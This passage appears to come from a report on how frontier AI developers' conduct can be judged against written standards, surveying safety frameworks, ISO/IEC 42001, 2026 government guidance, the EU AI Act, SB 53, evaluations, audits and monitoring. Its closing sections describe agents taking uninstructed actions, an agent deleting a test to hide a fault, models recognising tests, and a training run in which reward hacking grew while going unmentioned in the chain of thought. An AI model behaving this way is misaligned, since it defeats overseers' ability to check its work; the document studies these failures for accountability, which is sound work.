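CAST was an extreme case, but accepted treatments regularly fail trials. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. In 146 (40%), the practice proved no better than a lesser alternative, which the researchers called a reversal. Another 138 (38%) reaffirmed the practice, and the rest did neither.

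Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, reviewed 3,017 randomised trials, most of them published between 2003 and 2017 in *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, with the *New England Journal of Medicine* covered from 2011. They found 396 reversals, which is 13% of all the trials and about 24% of the 1,644 that did not test new practices.

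Neither figure is the share of medical practices that do not work, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if they could show even limited use outside a trial. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of their reversals, were inconclusive on 109 and did not exist for 78. Most of the practices were useless or poor value rather than deadly.

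Written standards sometimes recommend treatments that don't work. National stroke guidelines advised thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs, although few trials had tested them on people who had just had a stroke. In a trial published in 2009, clots developed in 10% of the patients who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adverse events were more common with the stockings, at 5% against 1%. Nurses who left the stockings off in 2008 would have been breaking a guideline, but their patients would have been slightly better off on average.

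### When to write a standard down

The stockings case shows the danger of writing a standard too early. The recommendation turned a plausible guess into a duty, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues observe that it is hard to persuade practitioners to give up an established practice. The Board acted too late on the lifeboat table, so for eighteen years an owner could answer any complaint about boats by pointing to the unrevised rule. Hurwitz and Lu note that AI standards are arriving unusually early, before engineers have stable norms or much experience of accidents, and they expect courts to treat the standards as evidence rather than as a safe harbour.

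A fixed review date reduces both dangers, because the responsible body must review the standard even if no one has complained. If the Board had followed the five-year cycle that ISO and IEC committees use today, it would have reviewed the lifeboat table in 1899, 1904 and 1909. That might not have been enough, since Chalmers did reconsider the table "from time to time" and left it unchanged each time. A review is more likely to work if the body has to publish its reasons and hear objections, or if events such as the launch of a ship much larger than any the table's drafters had in mind also trigger one.

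Reviewers also need new evidence. Scheduled meetings would not have revealed that encainide was harmful without a trial. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 129 guidelines that had gone through at least two editions between 1990 and 2019. The societies that issued them reversed only 11 recommendations and presented new evidence for 10 of them.

The other remedy is a performance-based rule, which sets a result and leaves the method open, such as "Carry a place for everyone on board." The number of places required would have risen as ships got larger, without anyone having to extend a table. Mersey recommended boats and rafts on this basis after the disaster. The Board's draft rules of September 1912 went further and required lifeboats for everyone, stowed at or beside the davits. In a Commons debate that October, recorded in Hansard, a member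 speaking for the shipowners accepted places for all but objected to fixing the method. He argued that so many heavy boats on the top deck could make some ships unstable, and that the rule would discourage better rafts and better ways of stowing them. He had an interest in looser regulation, but the point about stability was real.

Results are often harder to check than methods. *Draft Amendment of General Rules*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, contains both kinds of requirement for lifeboats. Each boat had to have "ample stability in a sea-way" when fully loaded, and its seats could be no more than 2 feet 9 inches above the bottom boards. An inspector can check the seats with a ruler, but has to load the boat or trust someone's calculation to judge its stability. A rule that requires a result therefore needs an agreed test, or people will argue about what words like "ample"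 mean.

Whoever writes a performance-based standard also has to choose the right result. A 1988 rule telling cardiologists to suppress premature heartbeats with any suitable drug would have been performance-based and easy to check with a heart recording, but it would have killed patients.

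## What has been written down for frontier AI

In 1912 anyone could check a ship against the Board of Trade's lifeboat table. Someone judging a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its time, has to choose among company policies, official advice, management standards and statutes, nearly all written since 2023. These documents differ in who agreed to them, how exact they are and whether anyone has to obey them.

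### Company safety frameworks

The most detailed documents come from the companies. In a frontier AI safety framework, a developer publishes how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023. The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) in October, just before the first international AI Safety Summit, and officials encouraged companies to publish their policies in time for the summit. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to writing frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the nonprofit that first proposed such frameworks.

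Most frameworks contain if-then rules. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards if the model has it. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what tools offered in 2021. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

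METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks include each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
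| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full capability | 7 |

The companies agree much less about the substance of their frameworks than about which topics to cover. Suppose tests find that a new model significantly helps a science graduate make and release a known germ that spreads poorly between people. That model would cross a threshold in Anthropic's framework, and Microsoft would rate it a high risk. It would fall short of the example threshold set by Magic, which builds coding models, because that example involves a non-expert making a viable pandemic agent. Cohere set no capability threshold and concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination. Leading developers now customarily write frameworks, but they have no common threshold.

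In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

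These percentages need cautious interpretation, partly because the benchmark comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the raters. A practice that suits a nuclear plant also may not suit an AI laboratory. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored only what companies had put in writing, so a careful company whose document lacked detail would score poorly.

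The 54% is more useful to an accuser than the median is. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the fact that one towing line had radios helped to show that other lines could have had them. Stelling and colleagues argue similarly that one developer's commitment is evidence against a rival's claim that the commitment is impractical. A commitment is weaker evidence than a working radio, because a company can promise something it never manages to do.

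The gap between median and best practice was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best commitments combined reached 75%. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. Other industries have had such arrangements for decades, so a developer could hardly claim they were unknown. In risk analysis, the best commitments combined reached only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers may still be working out the necessary practices there, which would make some of the shortfall a knowledge gap.

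Many commitments are also too vague to check. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. The exact wording matters, as it does with "shall" and "should" in an engineering code. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its precautions together. Some had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear explanation, so anyone alleging a failure has to find the version in force at the time.

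It is also uncertain how much following a framework reduces the danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Capability thresholds depend on those tests. In a foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature" and points to limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps.

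For the rest of the field, one company's framework is only a published proposal, much like an employer's internal safety rules. But the framework is strong evidence against the company that published it, because that company cannot plausibly claim it had never heard of a precaution it described in public.

### ISO/IEC 42001

One AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did go through the full international procedure of drafts, comments and ballots. A joint committee of ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. Compliance is voluntary, and an outside certifier can check whether an organisation complies.

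The standard concerns management systems. An organisation that adopts it must set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, run internal audits and correct any problems found. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can do this, from a bank with a customer-service chatbot to a frontier developer. The standard does not specify which capabilities are dangerous, how to test for them or how well a safeguard must work.

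Suppose a certified developer releases a model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can ask whether the company assessed its risks, who approved the release and whether staff followed the company's own procedure. If the company had never listed biological weapons as a risk, the auditor might criticise the assessment but could not cite a clause that requires the test. The Kansas City Building Code, by contrast, required engineers to design walkways for a load of 100 pounds per square foot.

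A certificate is still useful in an investigation because it means that dated risk assessments and records of decisions should exist, and these may show what the company knew. But it is weak evidence of whether the company took the right precautions against severe risks.

*Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published on 21 September 2026, calls for complementary national and international standards for frontier AI, with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. OpenAI would gain from having one set of rules instead of many, but its request also suggests that a leading developer does not think the existing standards are enough.

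### Government guidance from late 2026

Agencies in three countries published non-binding guidance between 12 October and 12 November 2026. All of it came after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so nobody had notice of it before that incident.

The American guidance is the most detailed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten "voluntary key practices", grouped under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. It was published by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau that investigated the Hyatt walkways. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed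 cybersecurity guidance on the closed environments in which developers test models.

The agencies draw on existing cybersecurity practice, including NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, and attach that framework's reference codes to most of the individual preparation measures. They also address what they call "SI control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. (SI stands for "super intelligence", their term for advanced AI.) The agencies write that these incidents "introduce new considerations beyond established cybersecurity best practice", because agents behave unpredictably and can act on their own.

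The reference codes help date the measures. If a measure has a code, an accuser can look in the older framework for evidence that security staff knew of it before October 2026. If it has none, the October document may be the earliest official source. A code does not prove that the measure was already known, because the agencies may have adapted an old principle in a way nobody had tried.

The guidance also varies in precision. The title of the first practice, "Design and Implement Technical Controls", could cover almost anything, but the agencies list specific measures under it. Two of these include the words "where possible", so people could still argue about whether those measures were feasible. The agencies also expect new technical solutions to "continue to reshape the details of implementation", and they left incident severity scores to future work.

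NIST had separately held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, announces a report on what they said, including gaps in how prepared organisations are. The remaining work includes updating NIST's general guidelines for responding to security incidents and clarifying how responsibility is divided among the companies that develop, deploy and use a model. Until that division is clarified, the fourth of the six questions, whether a precaution applied to this actor, will often be open to dispute.

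In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, writes that recent progress has "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". It sets out the new practices it considers most urgent, and says it wants to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It adds that it does not seek to mandate requirements. It could not easily do so anyway, because it has no legal power even to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

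The institute's statement therefore belongs in the row for published proposals, even though the institute has tested frontier models for three years. The statement is good evidence that experts knew of a problem by 12 October 2026, but poor evidence that they had a proven answer. The institute wrote in *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

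Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, from 12 November 2026, is narrower. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, publishes it for organisations that test the hacking abilities of AI models or want to use AI in cyber defence. It is particularly for cases where an agent can run code or reach a network, or where testers have switched off the model's own safeguards. It complements the directorate's broader advice on adopting AI agents and does not cover the production environments where agents do their everyday work. So someone alleging an adoption failure could cite it about a test conducted in December 2026, but not about an accident involving a company's deployed customer-service agent.

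Some key actions in the government's guidance for testers are easy to check, such as testing emergency shutdown procedures before relying on them. But a government can publish clear instructions without anyone else agreeing to them, and its advice becomes customary practice only once testers follow it.

### The White House commitment and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls", and notes that it keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation. "Morally binding" has no legal effect, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary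 controls* (2026) calls the controls voluntary.

The commitment began as a list of goals. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of those goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies may therefore appoint auditors before the standards those auditors will apply are finished.

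Without common criteria, two honest auditors can examine the same company and reach different conclusions. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Auditors have a commercial interest in such rules, but the argument does not depend on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had made a similar criticism in June of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, under which severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits would depend on steps that OpenAI had not specified.

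Secrecy is another difficulty. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the White House and the companies were developing a safety process but keeping many of its details confidential. A confidential rule can give fair notice to the companies that helped write it. Outsiders cannot use it to check those companies' conduct, though a court or an official inquiry might be able to obtain it.

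### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to developers of models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations belongs in this category. The duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them.

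These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Like "a place for everyone on board", these duties require a result, but most don't include a number to check. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluations to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". In German law, "state of the art" can require a precaution that most practitioners have not yet adopted, but European judges need not interpret it the same way. "Standardised" is harder to apply because developers and governments are still working out the protocols in many areas of frontier testing.

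The Code of Practice supplies some of the detail. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but according to Stelling and colleagues, it is one way for a developer to demonstrate compliance. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. METR quotes one of these, Measure 4.1, which requires measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached.

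An investigator could check whether the framework has a measurable tier above the model's present level. But the company decides where to put the tier, so it could comply by setting a threshold that most outside experts thought far too high.

The drafting of the Code resembled a standards committee's work. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. ISO and IEC would have to consider whether such a refusal was sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned, but the Code's drafters did not need Meta's agreement. The Code is therefore best placed close to the row for voluntary standards, though it has more legal effect than most documents there.

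Under the Act, the Code is a temporary aid until harmonised standards are available. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a developer who follows one is presumed to have met the duties it covers. A developer who neither follows such a standard nor adheres to the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission's first request for AI standards, in 2023, concerned high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, not frontier models.

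In September 2026 companies were still arguing over who should set the safety rules. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted industry-led standards. They argued that rapidly evolving industry practice, developed alongside government oversight, could reduce cybersecurity risks and avoid a race to the bottom. Turner's warning applies here too, even though these companies know more than most officials about their own models, because companies that write the standard also help decide which omissions count as failures.

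### What SB 53 can refer to

California went furthest in turning company frameworks into law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires "large frontier developers" to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. These developers have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

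Section 22757.12(a) lists what the framework has to describe. The first item is the developer's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework. The second is how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

The first item names no standard, and it requires a developer only to describe an approach, not to follow any particular document. A company might satisfy the wording by writing "We review published standards every year and have found none specific enough to adopt", provided the statement was true.

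A developer looking for a document to incorporate would find little. The national documents it could cite include the October practices and NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations of every kind. The obvious international choice is ISO/IEC 42001. A network of government institutes, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, has also produced newer guidance on evaluating AI. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, that the network had completed this guidance, its first on best practice, and that members were still raising open questions about how to evaluate AI agents. The guidance records agreement among governments, but it did not go through the ballots required for an ISO standard.

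"Industry-consensus best practices" is the vaguest category, since the law does not define whose agreement counts. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, publishes briefs that might qualify. Its *Foundational Security Practices* says that many ordinary software security practices are just as fundamental for frontier AI, but that developers must combine them with practices tailored to frontier AI's particular risks. The ordinary practices have a long history outside AI, but agreement within the association on the tailored ones may show only what its members find acceptable. The ISO/IEC definition of consensus also requires attention to others with a stake in the matter, such as people a misused model could harm.

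The American process safety rule is similarly open, but inspectors can apply it because engineers had already written codes for pipes, valves and wiring. California's legislators wrote their clause first and left the standards for later. One advantage is that the legislature won't have to amend the law to make developers describe how they deal with new standards. German legislators chose open formulas partly for this reason. Until those standards are written, an accuser cannot use the clause to identify a precaution.

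The law is more useful where a company has made a specific promise. Suppose one developer writes that it will test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and another writes that it "may consider" such tests "as appropriate". If both skip the tests, probably only the first has broken the law. The more specific promise therefore carries more legal risk, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

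How far this happens depends on how much detail California requires in companies' frameworks. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer and colleagues list this among the choices the state faces as it puts the law into effect. They defend the basic design, in which companies devise their own practices and government bodies verify their claims. They argue that companies hold much of the expertise and that premature rules could entrench ineffective policies. The compression stockings for stroke patients are an example of that danger. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's choices may matter elsewhere.

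### Where the documents fall on the table of grades

A binding law can make a company's promise enforceable without showing that anyone else accepts the precaution. The grades below therefore describe whole documents, and a particular clause may warrant a higher or lower grade.

| Document and date | How agreement was reached | Legal force | Precision | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks, from 2023 | Each company decided alone | Voluntary, unless a law such as SB 53 applies | From specific thresholds to "as appropriate" | Published proposal; writing one is a custom |
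| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | International committee and ballots | Voluntary | Good on management; no limits for dangerous capabilities | Voluntary standard |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | EU legislature | Binding | Broad duties | Binding rule |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Independent experts, after consultation | Voluntary; can help to show compliance | Often checkable, but companies set the thresholds | Close to a voluntary standard |
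| SB 53, 2025 | California legislature | Binding | Clear on publishing, open on content | Binding rule |
| White House commitment, September 2026 | President and six companies | Voluntary | Goals; control standards due in January | Published proposal |
| AI Security Institute statement, October 2026 | One government body | Voluntary | Identifies practices still to be developed | Published proposal |
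| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | Three government agencies | Voluntary | Mixed | Published proposal; the older security practices rank higher |
| *Securing AI testing environments*, November 2026 | Australian government | Voluntary | Some checkable actions, for testing only | Published proposal |

An accuser will often need more than one of these documents. If a large developer promised a test in its framework and released a model in spring 2026 without running it, the framework would identify the precaution and show that the company knew of it, and SB 53 would show that the company was required to run it. Neither document would support a charge against a rival that had never promised the test, so the accuser would need evidence that competent developers already agreed on the test and knew that it worked.

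## Which frontier AI precautions are settled enough to judge conduct by

An accuser can check a frontier AI precaution for agreement, precision and proof, as with any other practice, and can also check whether most developers take it. A precaution can be settled before it is common, but common use is good evidence that it was feasible.

### Surveys of experts

The best-known attempt to measure agreement is *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), for which Schuett and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups and received 51 replies. The survey listed 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and the average response to each was agreement. Five practices each had the support of 98% of respondents: risk assessments before release, tests for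 dangerous capabilities, third-party audits of models, restrictions on how people use a model, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Experts rarely agree this much, but the statements were short and general, which made agreement easier. The researchers also chose whom to invite, and nearly half of those people did not respond. At the time, most of today's safety frameworks did not exist, and few companies were running AI agents.

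Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures in 2024, and audits and risk assessments before release again stood out. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026. It asked how people oversee AI models and how that oversight might weaken, rather than counting how many of them endorse each precaution.

### Computer security and incident response

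A developer can require a second proof of identity as well as a password, give employees and programs only the access they need, install security updates promptly and keep logs. Banks and hospitals took these precautions long before frontier models existed, and the American agencies' October 2026 guidance draws on that practice.

Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights on a server that anyone with a shared password can reach. A criminal buys the password, copies the weights and uses the model for fraud. Someone who calls this an adoption failure can name the missing precaution (a second proof of identity), show that it was well known among security staff, and explain why it would probably have stopped a thief who had only the password. The charge is strong and does not depend on any standard for AI.

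It is harder to show that most developers take these precautions. Nearly all the published frameworks include a commitment to protect model weights, but outsiders can seldom check whether developers keep it.

Ordinary security is less settled as protection against a capable agent that already has legitimate access to a company's computers. Programmers have long run untrusted software in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps it away from everything else. Containing an agent skilled at hacking is a newer problem, so someone alleging an adoption failure cannot assume that a sandbox designed for ordinary software would have been enough.

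The same limit applies to incident response. Any large company should have a plan that states who takes charge, whom to call and how to shut systems down, and staff should rehearse it. Most plans are designed for an intruder whom staff can lock out. If the company's own agent has caused the damage, staff may also have to decide whether to stop every other copy of the model, including those customers are using. A developer with no plan has left out a settled precaution, but a developer whose plan did not cover that decision may have had a knowledge gap.

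### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The network of government institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. Evaluators should first write down which ability they want to measure and why. They should then adjust prompts and settings until the results show what the model can do at the level they care about, a step called capability elicitation. They should run each question several times, keep full logs and report how uncertain the result is.

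Elicitation matters because a model may fail a question in one wording and succeed in another. But evaluators who keep adjusting their prompts on the questions used for the reported score will get a misleading result. NAAIMES therefore recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five for exploration, roughly 70–80% of the total for adjusting the prompts, and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4, 146 and 50.

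Suppose the model answers 30 of those last 50 questions correctly, or 60%. The standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07,

so the model's true rate on questions of this kind probably lies between about 46% and 74%. If the company had decided that 70% would call for stronger safeguards, this test cannot tell it whether the model has reached that level. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many questions.

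An investigator can check from the records whether the evaluators kept the sets separate and tried more than one prompt, and whether they reported 60% as if it were exact.

But the guidance is narrow. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests, so a developer could argue that it does not apply to its own staff. It leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of agents, red teaming, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It also leaves out human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search. These studies are the most direct test of OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which concerns help to novices.

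The members had listed what they agreed on five months earlier. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives eight areas of agreement, most of them general, such as having clear objectives and making the main findings easy to understand. It also gives five open questions:

- whether evaluators should start from a theory of how an ability could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when money and time are short
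- how much to publish, since details of a test can help people misuse a model
- how flexible a template for reports should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, and not only the model

According to the AI Security Institute, the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France have since published their views on three of these questions (whole systems, publication and priorities). Each is one institute's view. The July guidance still describes priorities as an open question, along with how to measure a model's unstated awareness that it is being tested. The network plans to work on agents next.

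Testing reduces harm only if somebody acts on the results. A bad result is more informative than a good one. If a model produces correct instructions for making a toxin, evaluators know it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the evaluators may also have used poor prompts, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently.

Leading developers customarily test their models, and most of their frameworks specify when or how often. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a leading developer released a new frontier model in December 2026 without any test of whether it could help people make biological weapons, an accuser would have a good case on the third of the six questions. A complaint that the developer chose the wrong test would usually be much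 weaker, unless it concerned a specific mistake such as trying only one prompt.

### From test results to a safety case

The network's guidance does not cover interpretation, so developers need another way to get from test scores to a decision. One candidate is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their frameworks.

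In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that AI safety cases have little in common with those in established industries beyond the name and the basic idea. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design. They identify hazards, change the design to reduce them and keep the document up to date until the system goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases for a model's release, arguing that tests of the finished model found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not simply because test aircraft did not crash.

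They also criticise a published template in which test evidence directly supports the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The template has no step explaining why a model that fails those tests would also fail in a real attack.

Developers could reply that they have to rely on tests of the finished product because nobody can yet predict a large AI model's behaviour from its design as well as an engineer can predict an engine's. That is partly true, but a safety case could cover choices developers make earlier, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the training data. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, objects to safety cases because he thinks they encourage bad reasoning. He would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence.

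Specialists disagree about what an AI safety case should contain, and some doubt that developers should write one. Critics can hold a company to a promise to write a safety case, but they can't yet say that a company without one has skipped a settled precaution.

### Audits by outsiders

An expert who supported third-party audits in the 2023 survey could have had very different kinds of audit in mind. For example, suppose two firms each spend a month auditing the same developer. One sends thousands of dangerous requests to the company's public chatbot and reports that it refused nearly all of them. The other reads training records, interviews staff and discovers that engineers are using a stronger, unreleased model with no safeguards.

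In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out what a frontier AI audit would have to specify. It needs a list of risks, and theirs includes misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They think it should cover the whole company, including models that only employees use. The auditors need access to confidential information, and someone has to pay them without gaining influence over their findings. The report also needs to state the conditions under which it stops being valid, because a company can change its model within days of the auditors' visit.

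People who want audits can disagree about every one of these. Even the paper's many listed authors did not necessarily agree with all of it, according to a note on its first page. Some work for organisations that test, certify or insure products and could gain from more auditing, though this does not make their arguments wrong.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the highest reached in current practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally, with the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the third and fourth are not yet technically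 or organisationally feasible, so a charge that a developer should have had a fourth-level audit this year would fail the fifth of the six questions.

An audit also needs something to compare the company with. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against their own policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. The first two exist in writing, but people often still disagree about the third. Accountants can check a company's books against accounting standards, but an AI auditor who asks whether monitoring was adequate has no comparable document and may end up checking only that the company followed its own policies.

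There is little direct evidence that audits make frontier AI safer. The case for them rests largely on evidence from other fields, such as company accounts, consumer products and food, which counts as indirect under GRADE. Audits in those fields have also failed. Arthur Andersen, for instance, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

An accuser cannot rely much on custom either. Brundage and colleagues found in January that most outside assessments used public information and products, and that developers who gave deeper access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. A signatory to the White House commitment that has not hired an auditor by the 31 December deadline will have broken a specific promise, but that promise does not settle what the auditor should have examined.

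### Monitoring actions and written reasoning

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault and the agent instead deletes the test that revealed it, the action log shows the deletion, and the chain of thought may show that the agent did it to hide the fault.

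Companies run too many agents for people to read everything. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to have another AI model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers, starting with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, automated investigations and finally people.

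There is wide agreement that developers should monitor their agents, but much less on how many of an agent's actions a monitor has to review, how quickly someone must respond, or what share of misbehaviour the monitor has to catch. Saying that a company failed to monitor its agents properly is therefore too vague to be a charge. It would be specific enough to say that no person or machine reviewed what a particular agent did during three weeks with access to customers' accounts.

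Monitoring catches only some misbehaviour, and it may get worse. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening in the models AISI tests before release, in some cases faster than AISI expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured two abilities that make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Some improvements in basic training and design increased the first ability, and later training could increase the second. OpenAI calls both imperfect measures but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

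Evidence that a monitor caught a 2025 model cheating does not show that it would catch a 2027 model, so an accuser needs evidence that the monitor worked on a model similar to the one that caused the harm.

### The penalty in Google's training run

Training can also make the chain of thought less reliable as evidence. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write a program that recognises the grader's test questions and returns memorised answers. If developers penalise this using a grader that can see the chain of thought, the model can learn to keep using the shortcut without mentioning it.

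*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which such a penalty accidentally reached the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not disclose rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

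If those features fairly measure how often the model hacked, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted suspicious words in the chain of thought would have seen a large improvement even though the model was hacking more.

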